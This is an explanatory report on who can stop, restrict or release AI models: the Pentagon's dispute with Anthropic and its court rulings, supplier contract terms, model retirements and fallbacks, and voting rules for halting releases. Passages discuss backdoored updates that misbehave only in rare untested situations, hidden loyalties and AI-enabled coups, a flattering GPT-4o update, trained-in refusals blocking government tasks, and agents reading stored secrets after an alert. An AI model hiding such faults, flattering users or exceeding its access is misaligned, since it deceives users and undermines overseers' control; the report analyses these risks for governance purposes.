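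Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have affected far more than military software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had obeyed, Claude could have gone offline for everyone, and the Pentagon's power as a customer would have had nearly the same effect as a shutdown order. Its lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this part of the post. They also told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

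Civilian agencies obeyed the president within hours or days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to stop using Claude, presumably because more of its systems depended on it. A customer can always stop using a model, but stopping takes longer when more of its work depends on that model.

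### Why the Pentagon wanted the limits gone

Commanders need to know in advance that their equipment will work. If a supplier keeps the right to forbid some lawful missions, officers have to predict how the company will interpret its own terms, possibly in the middle of a battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a place in the chain of command, and thought Michael was describing an offer of flexibility. Even so, the offer would have been little use to officers with a few minutes to respond to a missile attack.

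A second incident added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the company did nothing to stop it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports the administration, argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" merely by reserving control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

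The democratic argument is also harder to answer. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike those of the next supplier, which could refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally. If every vendor set its own rules, the armed forces would have to follow several private codes of conduct that the public had not approved.

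The Pentagon said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD. If so, the limits on these uses would have restricted it little in practice, and the argument was mainly about who would decide what the limits meant.

### Why Anthropic kept them

Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. The exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

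Amodei's argument about weapons was technical. Anthropic believed that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake might kill the wrong people. He told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Makers of other military equipment also say what their products cannot safely do. But the Pentagon can run its own tests, and it may accept a risk that the manufacturer would not. The argument weakens as models improve, so it supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one.

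Anthropic objected to surveillance uses even if Claude made no mistakes, arguing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law was not written to address. American agencies can often buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read those records themselves, most people were protected because there were too few analysts. A model can combine the records of millions of people, but the law that permits the purchases has not changed.

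The word "lawful" raises a similar problem with weapons. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could therefore drop that safeguard on its own, which it could not do if the safeguard were a contract term that needed Anthropic's consent to change.

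The Pentagon's arguments give it good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The arguments are a much weaker justification for stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude to serve a civilian customer.

### Could Anthropic switch off an installed model?

The designation was based on a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 17 March he told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation.

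Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government did not rebut those statements. The first four answers in the table come directly from them, and the last is an inference from them.

| What Anthropic might do to Claude on Pentagon systems | Was it able to? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off or change an installed model | No | It has no access after delivery, and the model cannot change on its own |
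| Read what users type | No | A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them |
| Block a request | No | The monitor cannot intervene |
| Train a restriction into the next version | Yes | The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each version before approving it |
| Stop supplying new versions | Yes, unless a contract forbids it | The installed version would keep working but fall behind newer models |

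In his next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk in new versions. By summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an update so that it failed or misbehaved later.

Lin was unconvinced. Each new version of the model replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Before approval, testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks. The Pentagon had also audited the Anthropic technology it already used, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

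Lin's answer may give too much credit to testing. A developer could hide a fault by training the model to show it only in a rare situation that testers would probably not try. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. The risk is a reason to test every supplier's updates more thoroughly. To justify excluding only Anthropic, the government needed evidence that Anthropic was more likely than other suppliers to commit sabotage, and Lin found none.

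The practical ability to halt Claude on these systems therefore lay with the Pentagon and the companies running the platforms. Anthropic's influence came earlier, during training.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth used two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Lin blocked the designation in March while the case continued, and ruled it unlawful on 27 August.

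She read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. It had to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained no sign that it did. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

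Lin also concluded that the security rationale was a pretext. Michael produced his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

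Her constitutional findings were broader. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as having raised the risk, which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation for protected speech. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond before punishing it. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But Lin struck down the designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, Reuters reported.

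She did not order the Pentagon to keep Claude. The Pentagon could still end its contracts through ordinary procurement and choose suppliers that accept its terms.

### The appeals court's ruling

The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker. That court was therefore reviewing a separate designation and had no power to overturn Lin's ruling.

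Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation during the case. The judges refused on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

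On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

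According to the majority, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. Katsas wrote that because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He concluded that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance such risks.

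Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
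| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Missing procedural steps | Serious, because they might have changed the decision | Harmless, because they would not have |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

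The wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in her case, since § 4713 does not require a bad motive. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin reviewed the public denunciations and sweeping bans as well as one designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the other designation. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, after the same dispute, so it is difficult to see how speech could have driven one and been irrelevant to the other, even if a government can in principle drop a supplier lawfully and still break the law by punishing it the same week.

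The courts also described Claude differently, with Lin treating the two limits as purely contractual and the majority stressing restrictions inside the model. The only refusals that Lin's order describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about a military version with looser rules. Katsas's general point is still sound, because a refusal trained into the weights works without any action by Anthropic, and the customer may discover it only when the model declines a task.

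His reasoning would apply to other suppliers too. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If this counts as manipulating a product, the secretary could apply the label to any of them after a contract dispute.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company also objects that the Pentagon gave it no hearing before the designation. According to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026), it had notice on 4 March but did not receive the written determination until 19 March.

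The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, so Anthropic may have to turn to the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment.

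For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other federal agencies may still use it, as may contractors in their other work. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of bans would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The surviving designation should cost it less, because it doesn't cover civilian agencies or stop contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

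### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's post. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The weapons limit barred the AI from directing a weapon on its own only where existing law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it had added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

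OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards than on the contract. It said its models would run only in the cloud, it would keep control of its safety filters, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. Writing to his staff that night, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not neutral, but a filter cannot easily distinguish a lawful intelligence task from an abusive one when both involve summarising the same records.

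If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI kept more practical ability to interfere than Anthropic ever had. A company that controls the filters can block requests while the model is in use, an ability Michael's memo wrongly accused Anthropic of having. The Pentagon therefore probably objected less to what a supplier could do than to what it claimed a right to do. OpenAI had accepted that the law, rather than its own policy, would decide which missions were allowed.

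Google's terms appear to be weaker. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and Google must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A statement of intended use gives a supplier little to enforce, and the duty to adjust settings lets the customer have safeguards loosened.

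Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems before Hegseth's deadline and has not disclosed any exceptions. In May the Pentagon announced further agreements for classified work with Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, alongside OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot check the companies' descriptions against the binding text.

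| | Contract standard | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Supplier's technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Anthropic's usage policy | Both uses forbidden | None after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Explicit on surveillance; on weapons, tied to law and Pentagon policy | Keeps its own filters, by its account |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | A statement of what the system is intended for | Must adjust its settings on request |
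| xAI | All lawful use | None made public | Not disclosed |

### What one supplier's refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to. The Pentagon signed a deal with a replacement supplier within hours, though it planned to take about six months to remove Claude. That delay is a rough measure of the supplier's leverage. The delay would have been longer if no rival had offered a model of similar quality. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon still preferred a deal with Anthropic to doing without Claude.

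The refusal had some effect on the terms. The publicity made it awkward for competitors to accept the bare clause, and OpenAI tightened its contract within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, although their companies were taking its place. If those companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice. It could have accepted the limits, tried to use the Defense Production Act, or taken an open-weight model and trained it not to refuse.

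Joint resistance would be risky, however, because competitors that agree to refuse a customer can face an antitrust case. Refusing alone has also become more dangerous since September. Henderson wrote that under the majority's decision, a contractor in Anthropic's position must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A smaller developer that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon could hardly afford to refuse.

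## What business customers and dependent countries can decide

The Pentagon could bargain with Anthropic over terms and test each version of Claude before installing it. Most businesses accept a provider's standard contract and reach the model over the internet. They can stop using it whenever they like, but they have little say in how the provider changes the model or when the provider withdraws it. Foreign governments that rely on American models are in much the same position.

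### What the customer and the provider each control

A customer chooses which model to call, writes or buys the software around it, and decides which of its own systems an agent may reach. The hypothetical bank can therefore stop its payment agent without the developer's help. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have been able to set a monthly spending limit since July 2026, and requests fail once spending reaches it. Since September, administrators have also been able to make new access keys expire within a set period. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends expiring credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If the bank's agent has a key that expires every evening, it will stop even if nobody has noticed a problem.

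Many companies have not tested a way to stop their AI agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells data security software and benefits from such worries, but the figure would have to be far too high for most companies to have a tested way to do this.

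| Decision | What the customer can do | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent | Switch off its own software or revoke the agent's logins | Block the customer's key or stop a conversation |
| Change safeguards | Add its own checks, such as a clerk's approval | Retrain the model and change the filters |
| Choose a model | Pick any model the provider offers it | Decide what to offer, and to whom |
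| Retire a model | Leave early, or ask for more time | Set the date |
| Suspend an account | Negotiate better terms, if it is large enough | Suspend it on grounds listed in the contract |

A provider can interrupt a customer's work partway through. OpenAI runs automated checks for misbehaviour on agents that use GPT-6 Astra, and these can stop a conversation for review. If the bank used Astra, a check that the bank does not control could stop its agent halfway through the invoices.

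Providers also retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 23 November 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. That period, which includes Christmas, is short for a bank that has to test a replacement and get its compliance staff to approve it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but may give only two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

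A suspension can come without notice. According to a lawyers' article on Mondaq, Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits or that has become materially more expensive to provide. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks the wording of such contracts, shows that Anthropic may also suspend a customer if one of Anthropic's own vendors stops serving it. In each case Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. These terms leave the bank poorly protected, but they also make a safety halt cheaper for the developer, which would otherwise have to weigh thousands of claims for damages before halting a system.

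### One model with several sets of safeguards

Customers of the same provider can get different safeguards on the same model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as apparent attempts at distillation, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber classifiers. Fortune reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry limits but keep the cyber ones.

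OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks on systems the customer owns or has permission to test.

| Access | Who qualifies | What is looser | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Nothing | Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days (at launch) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards | The same 30-day retention (at launch) |
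| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | Identity checks; individuals also need a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra; special cyber models | Business verification and single sign-on; approved network addresses for the newest cyber model |

The provider decides who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could help strengthen security in general. It warns that buying its services does not guarantee approval. Anthropic said it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. Since October 2026 it has also offered three levels of access to newer models through a scheme that customers on paid plans can apply to join (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*).

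According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company that OpenAI has approved gets the looser limits only when its administrator enables them for particular staff or projects, and staff who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through ChatGPT must also switch them on. An employee therefore needs both companies' consent to use a less restricted model, and either company can withdraw its consent. OpenAI can still change what the approval covers. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but returns to the standard safeguards if it upgrades to GPT-6.1 Sol.

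TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI replaces the refusals it removes with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on permitted use and legal attestations. This protection is weaker in one respect, because monitoring may detect an attack only after it has begun, whereas a refusal can prevent it. OpenAI also cannot tell from a request alone whether a tester has permission to break into a system, so it has to trust the customer to some extent. A separate partner programme lets approved security companies build the models into products for their own clients, so OpenAI also relies on those companies' judgement.

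Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 because attackers can spread an operation over many requests and accounts, and monitoring for this needs records. The rule applies wherever Anthropic offers its models, so a company could not avoid it by buying Claude through another cloud. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms. Anthropic then worked with customers on an alternative intended to combine the privacy of keeping no data with monitoring over time (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Customers were able to change how this safeguard worked probably because Anthropic wanted to sell to banks and hospitals.

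### How OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor

Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose between several developers' models, had much less room to negotiate. When SpaceX, which develops Grok, bought Cursor, one of OpenAI's large customers became part of a competitor. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the editor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

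The proposed date gave Cursor 76 days. OpenAI's promise of six months' notice did not apply, because OpenAI was not retiring the models and other customers could still use them. Companies whose programmers relied on OpenAI's models inside Cursor had to choose between a different model and a different editor, although they had no part in the sale.

Anthropic had acted faster in a similar case. In June 2025, it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another code editor. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after a different company bought it.

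A provider would use the same controls to stop a customer whose agents were causing harm, though neither case involved a dangerous model. A customer can protect itself against either kind of cutoff by keeping a second supplier ready. Cursor already offered other developers' models, so losing OpenAI's would damage its product but not shut it down.

### How users brought back GPT-4o

Ordinary users have occasionally forced a provider to reverse a decision. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they missed its warmer manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By the following week it was on their menu by default, and Altman said OpenAI would give plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

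Reversing the decision was easy for OpenAI. It was still running GPT-4o for business customers who used the programming interface, so it mainly had to restore it to the menu of available models and supply enough chips. OpenAI also faced protesters who were paying customers and could cancel within minutes.

Customers had less influence the second time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, enterprise and university customers could keep using it inside their customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI). In October OpenAI told developers that the remaining versions in its programming interface would shut down on 14 January 2027. This gave them three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give six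 months for generally available models. OpenAI may count these versions as specialised, but its shutdown list gives no reason for the shorter period.

Users do not always press for the safer option. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people excessively. VentureBeat reported that one critic saw the later campaign to save GPT-4o as a symptom of the same problem, since the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If a developer has to halt a model because it manipulates its users, those users may demand its return.

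### Why dependence makes a halt harder

The more businesses rely on a model, the more a halt costs. Suppose *N* businesses depend on it, each loses *c* dollars a day without it, and the halt lasts *D* days. Their total loss is:

*N* × *c* × *D*

If a ten-day halt costs each of 10,000 businesses $20,000 a day, their losses total $2 billion. In the earlier example, going ahead with a dangerous model had an expected cost of $500 million, so even a regulator who cared equally about everyone's losses would leave the model running. If only 1,000 businesses depended on the model and it were just as dangerous, the halt would cost $200 million, and the regulator should order it.

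Nobody has a full count of *N*. A sales platform or accounting program may call a model without its users knowing which one. After the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, customer systems and routing rules for anything that could call the two models. It singled out software that automatically adopts the newest model. Such software could have made a company dependent on Fable 5 within three days of the model's release, without anyone deciding to use it.

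The June shutdown was a mild test because Fable was new and Anthropic's older models kept running. According to Techzine, some Glasswing organisations also appeared to keep Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. A sudden halt to a model that had handled payments and medical records for a year would do much more damage, and officials would face far more pressure not to order it.

### What Britain and other countries can do

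Foreign customers had even less control over the June shutdown than American ones. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government, so a British company using the model to find flaws in its own software had to wait.

The British government could not have prevented this. Its AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards and made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, but testing the model gave Britain no say over whether it stayed available. Keeping the servers in Britain would not have helped either, because a provider can disable a model remotely wherever it runs. The Mondaq article points out that Britain has its own export controls under a 2002 act. They can stop British technology from leaving the country but cannot make an American company supply a model.

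To address the gap in the government's powers, one member of Parliament proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was compromised and likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life. That might help against a dangerous system in a British data centre, but it would not help a hospital that had lost access to a model it needed. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market, but that power also can't keep a foreign model available.

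To keep a service running, a country needs a model, chips and staff that a foreign government can't easily take away. European governments had begun to invest in these before June 2026. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and Britain has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. These sums are small compared with the roughly $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The new data centres will probably use American-designed chips, whose export the US government could restrict. But once the chips have arrived, a country could use them to run a published model, which might keep essential services going even if it were weaker than the one it replaced.

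British companies may have to prepare before their government does. The Mondaq article argues that a shutdown is now foreseeable under British operational resilience rules, so a regulated firm without a plan for one could face penalties. It suggests using AI less in critical processes, having manual procedures ready, and choosing older models where they are good enough, since governments are less likely to order those halted.

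### Falling back to a weaker model

A halt would cost less if customers could switch immediately to a weaker model that people trust more. Developers would build and test this fallback in advance, much as hospitals have to keep backup generators. In the example with 10,000 businesses, a fallback that preserved 90% of the value of their work would cut the cost of the halt from $2 billion to $200 million. The halt would be worthwhile if the fallback preserved more than 75% of that value.

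Anthropic already does this for single requests, using Fable's classifiers to send some questions to Opus 4.8 and telling the user when that happens, but doing the same for every customer at once is harder.

The older model must still be running, with enough chips to serve everyone. If a provider uses 60% of its chips for its newest model and 30% for the older one, halting the newest model could suddenly triple the older one's traffic. The provider can load the older model onto the idle chips, but that takes time, and it is impossible if the emergency required cutting power to them. Retirement also leaves fewer older models to fall back on. Anthropic does not expect to retire Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027, and it has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, but a stored model has to be loaded and tested before anyone can depend on it.

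The customer also has to prepare. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and newer models sometimes require different settings. Greenberg Traurig adds that a company may need to check its promises to clients, its data-handling limits and industry rules before it switches. Suppose the bank's usual model misreads one invoice in 1,000 and the older one misreads one in 100. With 400 invoices a day, the bank would go from two errors in a five-day week to four errors a day. It could still use the older model if a clerk, trained beforehand, checked every large payment. For some tasks, ordinary software or a person would be a better fallback.

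Falling back to a weaker model does not help if that model has the same fault. Opus 4.8 could also produce the exploit that worried officials in June, so if that exploit had been a serious danger, moving everyone from Fable to Opus would not have removed it. Customers who fall back may also get a model that is easier to misuse, since Fable resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors in Anthropic's tests. An attacker might provoke a halt so that a weaker model is defending the systems they want to attack.

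Moving to an older model from the same provider also doesn't help when the provider is the problem, as it was for Cursor, or when a government stops all of the provider's models. Customers then need a second provider, which smaller companies are less likely to have. If many large customers switch to the same rival at once, it may run out of capacity.

Automatic switching can also defeat the purpose of a halt, for example if the bank's standby model keeps paying the thief. The bank should switch automatically when its provider has a power cut, but wait for a person to check the agent when the provider has stopped it for safety. It can do that only if the provider states the reason when it cuts the connection.

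## Proposals for dividing the power to stop and release AI

If a single person or agency controls an AI system's off-switch, they may fail to use it or abuse it. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff left a hacking test running after a warning, and in August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for public criticism. But if several parties must agree before anyone can act, the decision may come too late. In July OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets within three hours of the alert, which left little time to convene a committee.

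### How a small group could seize power

The gravest abuse would be a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people take over a country. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. AI systems that do the same work could remove that obstacle. Davidson also discusses the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

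This could happen in several ways. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems trained to obey him. Someone at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* raises a similar worry about an automated drone army, which might obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers would question.

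Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and to train the models to follow that rule. They also propose that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, that several parties have access to the strongest models and know what they can do, and that governments buy from more than one developer.

There are good objections to these proposals. A coup needs physical force, which people still provide almost everywhere, so the danger depends on armies handing much of their work to AI. Wider access to a powerful model also makes theft and ordinary misuse more likely. And a model that refuses unlawful orders must be able to tell what is lawful, which is hardest in a constitutional crisis, when both sides claim the law supports them. Other critics worry more about AI systems seizing power themselves. But the two dangers are connected, because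 conspirators who relied on AI would have to give it wide powers and remove the people who might have supervised it.

The argument also makes some halts look less safe. In September 2026 Elon Musk said that AI research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but the company's leaders can keep using it, and for a while they may be the only people with anything like it.

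### One vote to halt, or three to release

Suppose a developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator each examine a model before release. Each spots a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can halt the release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. A safe model gets through only when none of them raises a false alarm, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time.

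| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three can halt | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree to halt | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to halt | 34.3% | 0.1% |

A two-thirds vote stops more dangerous releases than a single decision-maker does, and blocks fewer safe ones. Whether any one party should be able to halt a release depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If 20 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous, letting any one party halt a release would stop about four more dangerous ones than a two-thirds vote, but would also block about 238 more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 63 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The harm from a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would easily exceed that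 threshold, but the harm from one that sometimes gives bad tax advice would not.

Letting any one of three parties halt a release has the same effect as requiring all three to approve it, as long as they all answer. Suppose each party has a 20% chance of missing the deadline. If silence counts as consent, the three parties stop 91.5% of dangerous releases and block 22.1% of safe ones. Requiring all three to sign stops 98.6% of dangerous releases but blocks 62.7% of safe ones, mostly because someone hasn't replied. Under the signature rule, an understaffed regulator would hold up models it had no objection to.

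The number of votes required can also depend on how long the halt lasts. One party could stop a system for 48 hours, but a second would have to agree to extend the halt. A false alarm would then usually halt the system for two days. This seems the most promising way to resolve the dilemma for a running system, because speed matters most at the start and a second opinion can follow.

All these figures assume that the parties miss dangers independently of each other, which is hard to achieve when their evidence comes from the developer. Suppose a fifth of all dangers leave no trace in the records that the developer hands over. Even if each party still spots 70% of dangers overall, giving each of them the power to halt would stop only about 80%, and adding ten more evaluators who read the same records could not raise the share above 80%. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*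 reports that METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps.

Shared pressure has a similar effect. If evaluators fear losing access and keep quiet about half of the dangers they find, each reports 35% of all dangers, and the three together stop 72.5%. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions took into account the risk that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

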